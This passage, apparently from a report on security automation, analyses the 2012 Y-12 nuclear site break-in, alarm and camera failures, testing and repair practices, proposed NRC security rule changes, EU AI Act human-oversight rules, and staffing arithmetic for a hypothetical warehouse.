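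The site's quarterly reports to headquarters relied on the contractors' self-assessments. According to GAO, the contractor's monitoring system did not track nuisance alarm rates or equipment maintenance until after the break-in, and the contractor left known security problems out of its quarterly reports. The Energy Department had scaled back its own inspections between 2010 and 2012, partly because officials and contractors had complained that oversight was excessive.

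As a result, the NNSA rated Y-12's security "excellent" and "good" in 2011, although the site had not faced a full force-on-force exercise, a simulated attack on the guards and their equipment, since 2009. Both facts come from *Security at Y-12 nun too good* (2012), a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists column by two staff members of the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group. Senior NNSA officials told the inspector general that they had regarded Y-12 as one of their most innovative and best-performing sites.

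### The night of 28 July

The protesters were Michael Walli, Greg Boertje-Obed and Megan Rice, an 82-year-old nun. They cut through three fences with bolt cutters around the building that holds the site's weapons-grade uranium. Rice later told POGO that they had not expected to get past the first fence, which they assumed was electrified.

The sensors worked, and the protesters set off many alarms on the fence line, according to a federal official's letter reported by Oak Ridge Today, a local news site. The DOE Office of Inspector General describes several failures in checking what had caused the alarms. The fixed camera that should have shown the spot had been out of service for about six months. An officer inside the building, at a post right beside where the protesters entered, used a movable camera instead. Policy prohibited this unless the camera was locked in position, partly because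 an intruder could watch it turn and stay out of its view. The camera showed the protesters cutting through the fence, but the officer missed them.

Another officer silenced a local alarm without looking out of the gun port or the window. When the protesters began hammering on the building's wall, officers assumed they were maintenance workers. The officers said such workers often turned up at night without warning, but the office that manages the site's shifts said the guards' employer helped approve the work. The inspector general could not reconcile the two accounts.

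Communication was also poor. Nobody told guards at the start of a shift which equipment was out of order, so they often found out only when they tried to use it. Supervisors sent the first two responders by mobile phone, although the rules required an encrypted radio that every guard on the channel could hear. The first officer to arrive stayed in his vehicle to take a call from a supervisor, and told the inspector general that he noticed the protesters only when they walked up to surrender. He then let them wander about and take things out of their backpacks. By POGO's account, the protesters had about 20 minutes to hang banners, paint slogans and splash blood on the walls before a guard appeared.

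The May review had been right about the alarms, and the inspector general accepted its finding. But the review covered only the alarm system, and Sandia's method does not count an alarm as a detection unless someone assesses it. If guards correctly assess only one alarm in ten, the site detects at most 10% of intruders, even though its sensors could still get an excellent score when tested alone.

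The protesters never got inside the uranium building, so the break-in does not prove that an attacker could have stolen anything. But Augustine saw little reason why a well-armed group could not have followed them onto the site. The fences were also supposed to delay intruders while guards responded. The NNSA had planned another barrier around the building but dropped it during construction, which ended in 2008. One official said the building was strong enough without it, while others said the agency wanted to save money.

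### The upgrade three years later

After the break-in, Y-12 reclassified its cameras as critical within 24 hours and started repairs. One of the repaired cameras failed again within days. The guard contractor cancelled its planned job cuts, and the NNSA put the guards under the same contractor as the alarms and cameras. At headquarters, the NNSA reorganised its security office in 2013 and largely reversed the change in early 2014. According to GAO, it did both without first writing the security plan that its task force had called a priority.

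The Argus project finished in 2013, on schedule and within budget, and met all of its baseline requirements. But the DOE Office of Inspector General concluded in 2015 that the system did not fully meet the site's security needs. To save money, the project had kept the old sensors and wiring cabinets. Argus was more sensitive than the system it replaced, so it raised more alarms from the same ageing equipment.

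The maps that operators used to find an alarm were cluttered with car parks and other unnecessary detail, and their labels did not match the ones operators knew. The project manager had put off dealing with these complaints until after the switch, and security officials had been asked not to raise them at daily meetings. Nearly half of the significant problems remained at the time of the audit.

From May 2012 to July 2014, more than 35% of the alarms operators dealt with each month were false or nuisance alarms. Almost none of the others can have been caused by intruders. Authorised staff, tests and people opening doors probably set them off, and these alarms also took up operators' time. Operators told the auditors that constant nuisance alarms made it harder to work efficiently.

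Site officials said they would keep using additional staff to make up for the system's faults, at significant extra cost, until they had the money to replace the old equipment. New technology had been a reason for needing fewer guards in 2012, but by 2015 the site needed more people because of its faults. A review that the site commissioned estimated that finishing the work would cost about $300 million, although the NNSA said the true cost was unknown.

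Y-12 had been planning the upgrade since 2004, although *Y-12 Drops the Ball on Security Upgrades*, an article on the audit by the watchdog POGO, describes it as a response to the break-in. The date matters because the extra alarms from Argus were already reaching operators before the protesters arrived. POGO blames poor financial discipline more than lack of money, since the agency spent a little over $50 million of the $80 million it had made available. The auditors do say that the $80 million limit led officials to leave out the new sensors and cabinets, but they don't explain why so much of the money went unspent.

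### Other explanations

Poor discipline explains much of what happened that night. An officer who looked out of the window would probably have seen the protesters, whatever was wrong with the cameras. Discipline at the site had been weak for years. Earlier inspector general reports had found that guards saw the scenarios for a performance test in advance, spent about 40% less time on combat refresher training than planned, and signed for training they had not received. Augustine heard of cheating on proficiency exams and of leaked warnings about supposedly unannounced tests. The *Mies Executive Summary and Report* (2005), an independent review of NNSA security, had warned that cultural problems would erode the agency's ability to protect its sites.

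But the guards' bad habits cannot explain why managers left the camera broken or cancelled the patrols. The equipment had also produced so many false alarms that the guards expected to find nothing when one sounded. Augustine said the false alarm rate was orders of magnitude higher than any he had encountered, and members of Congress heard that alarms set off by animals might have "numbed" the guards, as Oak Ridge Today reported.

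The only person fired was the first guard on the scene, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, which reports that other employees moved to new posts or retired. The guard's employer accused him of turning his back on the protesters, and the inspector general found that he had looked away from them. He said he did not recall doing so, and Rice said she never saw him do so. Deputy Energy Secretary Daniel Poneman told Congress that the department had removed senior federal and contractor managers from their positions, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *DOE Management and Oversight of Its Nuclear Weapons Complex* (2013).

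Split contracts made the problems harder to fix. One company ran the alarms, cameras and repairs, and another supplied the guards, who relied on the cameras but could not order repairs. The guard contractor raised many concerns about the upgrade and recommended delaying parts of it, but the other company's project manager classed many of these concerns as enhancements for later. The Savannah River nuclear site in South Carolina had the same arrangement, with the same guard company, and its managers were confident that it worked. Augustine concluded that the management structure had made the failure easier but was not its root cause.

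Low budgets are a weaker explanation. The NNSA's spending on physical security roughly doubled from $360 million in 2001 to $728 million in 2008, and was still $680 million in 2012, according to GAO. Those figures cover all the agency's sites, are not adjusted for inflation and exclude construction projects, so money may have been tighter at Y-12 than they suggest. But Augustine noted that the site repaired equipment within days of the break-in after leaving it broken for months, so a lack of money probably hadn't delayed those repairs. The other sites with the most dangerous nuclear material also faced pressure to cut costs, and a review after the break-in found that the risks that led to it were not prevalent there.

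The evidence of over-reliance is strongest for the managers. They cut patrols partly because of new technology, while nuisance alarms were rising and cameras were broken. The inspector general called the confidence in Y-12's security "unjustified". A patrol might not have met the protesters that night, but the managers had little basis for assuming that the site could do without one.

The guards made the opposite mistake and ignored correct alarms, which Parasuraman and Riley would call disuse. Each mistake made the other much more dangerous. Guards who believed the alarms could have stopped the protesters at the fences without any patrol, and managers who shared the guards' doubts would have had good reason to keep the patrols and repair the cameras.

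## Testing, backup and staffing that keep reliance in proportion

Managers at Y-12 had reports on individual devices, but no recent test, such as a staged break-in, of whether a fence alarm would bring guards to the right place in time.

### Staging a break-in

In a whole-chain test, a tester whom the guards do not know tries to get in, and an observer times each step from the first alarm to the guards' arrival. The guards should not expect the test, but a supervisor has to know about it to stop it if anyone reaches for a weapon. Armed guards at nuclear plants know when a mock attack is coming, so those exercises show what guards can do when they are ready.

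A few tests can expose a weak site, but they cannot prove that a site is strong. A site that stops only half its intruders has about a 6% chance of stopping four testers in a row (0.5⁴). But 12 successes in a row, which take a year at one test a month, show with 95% confidence only that the success rate is at least about 78%.

Poor records can make covert tests less useful. The Federal Protective Service (FPS), which hires contract guards for US federal buildings, recorded 529 covert tests between fiscal years 2020 and 2023. GAO's *Federal Protective Service* (2025) excluded 41 of them, mostly because the written accounts did not describe a usable test or support the recorded result. Staff had marked similar outcomes as a pass in some cases and a fail in others. They attributed more than 80% of failures to "human factor", even where the account pointed to faulty equipment or to a guard who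 found the item and told nobody. That label gives managers little basis for any response except more training.

The NRC has run mock attacks on nuclear power plants since 1991. In April 2026 its commissioners voted to phase these out by 2028 and have each plant run its own while the NRC observes, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). The NRC will still choose the target, and its *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026) says it will keep its authority to approve scenarios. The agency will stop labelling the results "effective" or "ineffective". Jeremy Groom, an NRC official, argues that plants know their own buildings best and that both sides learn more when nobody is trying to win.

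He may be right about the learning, but the people being tested will now help write the test. Y-12's managers also looked good on their own assessments. Without labels, outsiders will find it harder to tell whether plants are getting better or worse. Recording how long the guards took at each step would preserve most of that information without declaring a winner.

### Test threats on the operator's screen

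Whole-chain tests are too expensive to run every day, but a site can test its operators daily. Airports already do this with baggage screeners. Software adds a picture of a gun or a bomb to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. If the screener presses a button to report it, a message reveals that it was a test, and if the screener misses it, a different message appears.

The best evidence for the method is the experiment described earlier, in which bursts of frequent targets with feedback were the only remedy of seven that helped people find rare ones. In *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (2013), Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues found that trained screeners, like students, missed more targets when targets were rare.

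An alarm station could do the same with recorded clips of people at the fence. At a site with 100 nuisance alarms a day, adding 11 test clips would mean that about one alarm in ten showed a person. At 15 seconds each, the clips would take less than three minutes of operator time a day. They would provide about 4,000 tests a year, or 800 for each of five operators, enough to measure an operator's hit rate to within two or three percentage points.

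Operators may start treating real intruders as tests. With one real intrusion a year, a person on the screen would be a test about 4,000 times out of 4,001. The console therefore has to identify each test within seconds of the operator's answer, so that the operator can treat everything else as real. The test clips must also look like live pictures and never hide a live one. Operators will probably raise more false alarms too, as the volunteers did in the experiment.

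These tests improve only the skill they exercise, so practice with X-ray pictures does not teach anyone to search a person. In undercover tests of American airports reported by ABC News in 2015, one tester set off an alarm, but the officer who searched him missed the fake explosive taped to his back.

### Repair deadlines and daily totals

Equipment can be out of order for two reasons, because nobody has noticed the fault or because nobody has repaired it. If a site tests a device at regular intervals, a fault goes unnoticed for half an interval on average:

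average downtime = half the test interval + repair time

Suppose a camera breaks once for every 365 days that it works. The share of time it works then depends heavily on both habits:

| Test interval | Repair time | Share of time working |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 1 day | 99% |
| 7 days | 10 days | 96% |
| 90 days | 10 days | 87% |
| 7 days | 6 months | 66% |

US nuclear power plants must test an intrusion alarm in continuous use at least every seven days, according to the federal regulation *Requirements for physical protection of licensed activities in nuclear power reactors* (eCFR). They must also test radios at the start of each shift, links to the local police daily, and any repaired device before it goes back into service. The regulation separates these checks, which show whether a device works, from performance tests, which show how well it detects. Y-12, which is governed by other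 rules, did only the first kind of test and did it badly.

The Department of Energy required its sites to begin repairing critical equipment within 24 hours, but NNSA policy set no deadline. A senior contractor official at Y-12 told the DOE Office of Inspector General that critical repairs were due in five to ten days, then conceded that this was only a goal.

Deadlines also fail if a substitute makes the repair seem unnecessary. The NRC's rule requires a compensatory measure to protect the site as well as the equipment did before it broke, and the plant must put the measure in place within a set time. An hourly patrol in place of a camera fails that standard. But the rule sets no limit on how long the substitute may last. At the Pantex weapons plant, contractors needed federal approval for each substitute, which gave someone outside the company a reason to ask about the repair.

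A daily report of broken equipment is useful only if it shows where the gaps are. If six of a site's 200 devices are out of order, 97% are working, wherever the six are. If they are in different zones, each of those zones still has other protection, but if they are the fence sensor, buried cable and camera in two neighbouring zones, anyone can cross there undetected. Since a site is only as secure as its weakest route, someone should recalculate the chance of stopping an intruder on each affected route every day, which takes little more than a spreadsheet and an hour of a supervisor's time.

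### Backups that share nothing

Reducing what backups share usually helps more than adding another backup, as the earlier arithmetic showed. The NRC's rule applies this idea to alarm stations. Each plant needs two, both staffed at all times, and the attackers it must plan for must not be able to disable both with a single act. The inside of the main station must not be visible from the perimeter. Perimeter sensors need an uninterruptible backup power supply, and fixed radios and telephones need independent power. An operator cannot switch off a sensor unless the operator in the other station agrees.

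The control room at Nahal Oz, which stood in view of Gaza, would not have met most of these requirements. Meeting them is expensive, since staffing a second station around the clock costs about $168,000 a year at average guard wages. A warehouse could get part of the benefit by sending its alarms to an outside monitoring company over a mobile network, with battery backup for the equipment. It could then cut the mains power and the main network one evening, with extra guards on site, and see what still worked.

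The rule does not require the two stations to use equipment from different suppliers. Using two suppliers protects against a shared software fault but creates other work. Y-12 kept a second access-control system that it could not connect to Argus, and the DOE Office of Inspector General found that this added to operators' workload. Y-12 did this to save money, not to create a backup, but any site that buys from two suppliers faces the same problem. Using two suppliers makes most sense where one fault would be a disaster, such as on vault locks.

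### Practising without the machines

Guards need to practise the work that the equipment normally does for them. Once a month, a supervisor could switch off the camera software in one zone for an hour, have the guards on duty patrol and watch it unaided, and send in a tester to see whether they notice. The zone is less protected during that hour, so the drill needs extra staff or a quiet time of day.

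The evidence on drills is indirect. The earlier study of airline pilots suggests that drills should concentrate on working out what is happening, such as where an intruder has gone when the tracking fails, because the pilots found diagnosing problems harder than flying by hand. There seems to be no experiment showing how often guards need such drills, so a site would have to start with a guess and adjust it based on the results.

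The NRC currently requires four tactical drills a year and requires every member of each guard shift to take part in one force-on-force exercise a year. In June 2026 it proposed cutting this to two drills a year and one exercise every three years for each guard, although every plant would still hold at least one full exercise annually (NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026)). The agency argues that plants have mature training programmes and that their guards have consistently shown the necessary skills. But those guards trained under the present schedule, so their record is weak evidence of how they would perform with half the drills and a third of the exercises.

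### Showing operators when to doubt the system

Operators can also check more carefully if they know when the system is likely to be wrong. They can't judge this from a score such as "person, 0.9", because the chance that the alert is right depends on how common intruders are. A more useful display would show that 3 of the last 200 similar alerts involved a person. This needs a record of what caused each alarm, which the NRC's rule already requires plants to keep.

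The evidence on displaying an aid's confidence is mixed. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration*, gave pilots in a simulator an imperfect aid for dealing with ice on the aircraft. Pilots who saw the aid's confidence change stalled less often than pilots who knew only its overall reliability. But in the signal-detection experiment described earlier, people made poor use of a good aid even though it displayed its certainty.

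A display of the conditions in which sensors are known to work poorly may be more useful, because it covers intruders who trigger no alert. The NRC's rule requires an automatic signal when part of the alarm system fails or runs on backup power. The buried cable in Vermont had not failed in that sense when frozen ground stopped it from detecting anyone. A site could mark the zone amber whenever the soil temperature drops below freezing, which would need a thermometer and a season of tests to find the exact limit. If too many zones were amber, operators would come to ignore this warning too.

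### The proposed changes to US nuclear rules

The June 2026 proposal would change staffing as well as training. Plants must currently keep at least ten armed responders on site with no other duties that could interfere with that role. The proposal would remove that minimum and let each plant work out how many it needs. With the Commission's prior approval, a plant could rely entirely on the police or other outside armed responders. The NRC also says that modern detection technology has reduced or removed the need for cleared strips beside the fence. It expects the whole package, which also changes drug testing and other rules, to save the industry and the agency between about $45 million and $52 million a year.

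The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, says that the old rules reflect past threats and technologies, and that the proposed ones remove unnecessary burden "without compromising security" (NRC). Edwin Lyman, a nuclear safety specialist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, calls the proposal a throwback to a time of "dangerous complacency" about terrorism (*US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes*). The group warns that owners could fire their armed guards and depend on the local police. It doesn't mention that this would need approval, but the concern is sound. Outside responders are enough only if barriers can hold attackers off until the responders arrive. A reactor designed to delay attackers for a long time might manage that, but an older plant with police 25 minutes away probably could not.

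The proposal is stricter on maintenance in one place. It would prohibit sites that hold nuclear material of moderate strategic significance from using substitutes instead of making timely repairs. In July the NRC extended the public comment period (NRC's *Extension of Comment Period on Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026)), and the ten-responder minimum was still in force.

### The EU's rule on human oversight

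The European Union's AI Act (2024) is unusual in naming automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a system's output. Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, stay aware of this bias, ignore or reverse an output, and stop the system. When software identifies someone from a distance by face or another physical trait, at least two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing and border control where it would be disproportionate.

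The article covers only the uses that the Act classes as high-risk, so it misses much of the equipment described here:

| System | Does Article 14 apply? |
|---|---|
| Cameras or robots that match passers-by against a list of faces | Yes, where the Act permits them at all |
| Software that detects people for border control | Yes, at EU borders |
| Intruder detection at a power station or waterworks | Possibly, if it counts as a safety component of critical infrastructure |
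| A door that checks a face against the holder's own badge | Generally no |
| Gun detection in a school, or intruder alerts at a warehouse | Generally no, unless the software also identifies people |
| Military weapons | No, because the Act excludes military systems |

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in the table, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws regulate, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Evidence that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias suggests that making operators aware of it will not be enough. The power to stop the system is more promising, as is the second reviewer, provided that this person cannot see the first reviewer's answer.

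### Safeguard or scapegoat

Critics doubt that human oversight of automated systems provides much protection. Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares the operator of an automated system to the part of a car that collapses in a crash. The operator takes the blame for failures they had little control over, which protects the system and the people who built it. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) reviews 41 such policies and argues that people cannot do the checking the policies expect, and that requiring it makes faulty software look safe.

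Several cases fit this argument. Y-12 fired the first guard on the scene, and an Army board wanted to reprimand the officer in the F/A-18 shooting although he had done what the Army trained him to do. But people sometimes catch the machine's mistakes. School safety staff in Baltimore County cancelled the alert about the crisp packet within two minutes.

A human reviewer is a safeguard only if the job allows it. Reviewers need enough time, information besides the software's label, and permission to reject that label without being punished for delay. An employer can then test whether they catch mistakes by inserting clips with wrong labels. If a reviewer accepts 45 of 50 such clips, the review has caught only 10% of the errors. An employer who knows this and keeps the arrangement is mainly using the reviewer as someone to blame, and the managers who set the workload should answer for the result.

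### Human guards under the same test

Critics of automated security often compare it with a perfect guard. Undercover tests of real guards and screeners have produced poor results:

| Test | Threats caught |
|---|---|
| FPS's own tests of its guards, reported in 2010 | 18 of 53 |
| Undercover tests of airport checkpoints, reported by ABC News in 2015 | 3 of 70 |
| FPS's own tests, fiscal years 2020 to 2023 | About half of 488 |
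| GAO at 14 federal buildings, reported in 2025 | 14 of 27 |
| GAO at veterans' hospitals, reported in 2026 | 0 of 30 |

In the 2025 tests, GAO's investigators carried a bag containing a baton, pepper spray or a multi-purpose tool with a knife. They did not choose the buildings at random, so the result does not represent all federal buildings, though it agrees with FPS's own larger set of tests.

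The hospital result mostly shows what happens when nobody searches visitors. Investigators carried a prohibited weapon into 30 medical facilities of the Department of Veterans Affairs, only two of which had metal detectors (GAO). According to Government Executive (2026), one of the two detectors was not in use, and officers did not act on an alarm from the other. The second case resembles the failure at Y-12, where the sensor also worked but nobody assessed the alarm.

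Human guards are not always available either. Officials told GAO that a lack of guards has closed Social Security offices 510 times since 2022. Guards are also expensive. The FPS pays almost $1.7 billion a year for just over 13,000 of them, or about $130,000 each. That is three times the average wage of a private guard, because the contract price covers more than wages.

These results do not show that machines are better than guards. A fence sensor's 95% is for one step under test conditions, while the guards' 52% is for finding deliberately hidden items. When Evolv's scanners were tested on that harder task in schools, they missed a knife at one setting and raised false alarms half the time at another. None of the tests in the table made a fair comparison, which would give the same testers the same objects at one checkpoint with the machine and one without it, and count both misses and false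 alarms.

The results weaken the assumption that having a guard on a post keeps it secure. People do worst at watching and searching, and machines can take over much of that work, but guards still have to respond to threats. In 2019, FPS guards stopped a shooting at a federal building in Dallas, which no scanner could have done.

### Which posts one site can cut

Consider an imaginary medicines warehouse with four posts from 8 p.m. to 6 a.m.: an alarm operator, a mobile responder, a foot patrol and a gatehouse guard. A break-in takes 12 minutes from the fence to the getaway. The site's own tests give these figures:

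- The fence sensors detect 90% of intruders, or 50% when the ground is frozen, and work 95% of the time.
- The operator correctly assesses 85% of real alarms, and the message gets through 98% of the time.
- The responder needs four minutes and arrives in time in 90% of cases. The police usually need 25 minutes and arrive in time in 5%.
- The patrol passes each point once an hour and calls the responder if it sees anything, so it gives a useful warning in 8 of every 60 cases, or 13%.

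On an ordinary night, the alarms alone lead to a successful response in

0.90 × 0.95 × 0.85 × 0.98 × 0.90 ≈ 64% of break-ins

The patrol has a 13% chance of catching each of the others, which raises the total to 69%. The same calculation for other arrangements gives the share of break-ins that the site stops:

| Posts kept | Ordinary night | Frozen ground | Alarm network down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator, responder and patrol | 69% | 44% | 13% |
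| Operator and responder | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| Responder and patrol | 13% | 13% | 13% |
| Operator and patrol | 4% | 2% | Under 1% |

The site must keep the operator to check alarms and the responder to attend burglaries that the system would otherwise only record. The gatehouse guard adds nothing to these figures. If only a few lorries arrive at night, the site can cut that post at night and have the operator open the gate by camera and intercom. It should keep the guard by day, when somebody has to check loads.

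Whether to keep the patrol is a close decision. The patrol costs about $70,000 a year in wages and, on an ordinary night, raises the share of intrusions stopped by five percentage points. If test clips raised the operator's assessment rate from 85% to 90%, the site would stop 68% of intrusions without the patrol, recovering most of what it lost by dropping it. But the patrol is the only protection left on the worst nights, so the site should cut the regular patrol and bring it back whenever the ground freezes or the alarms fail. If that happens on 40 nights a year, the patrol would cost about $7,700. After a sudden failure, the responder has to start patrolling at once to reduce the gap in protection before someone arrives.

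This decision depends on the operator correctly assessing 85% of alarms. If the true figure is 30%, the site stops 23% of break-ins without the patrol and 33% with it, and should make no cuts until it has fixed the alarm station. Twenty staged break-ins would be enough to tell the two cases apart. A site that stops 64% of intruders would stop at least ten of the 20 testers more than 90% of the time, while a site that stops 23% would do so less than 1% of the time.
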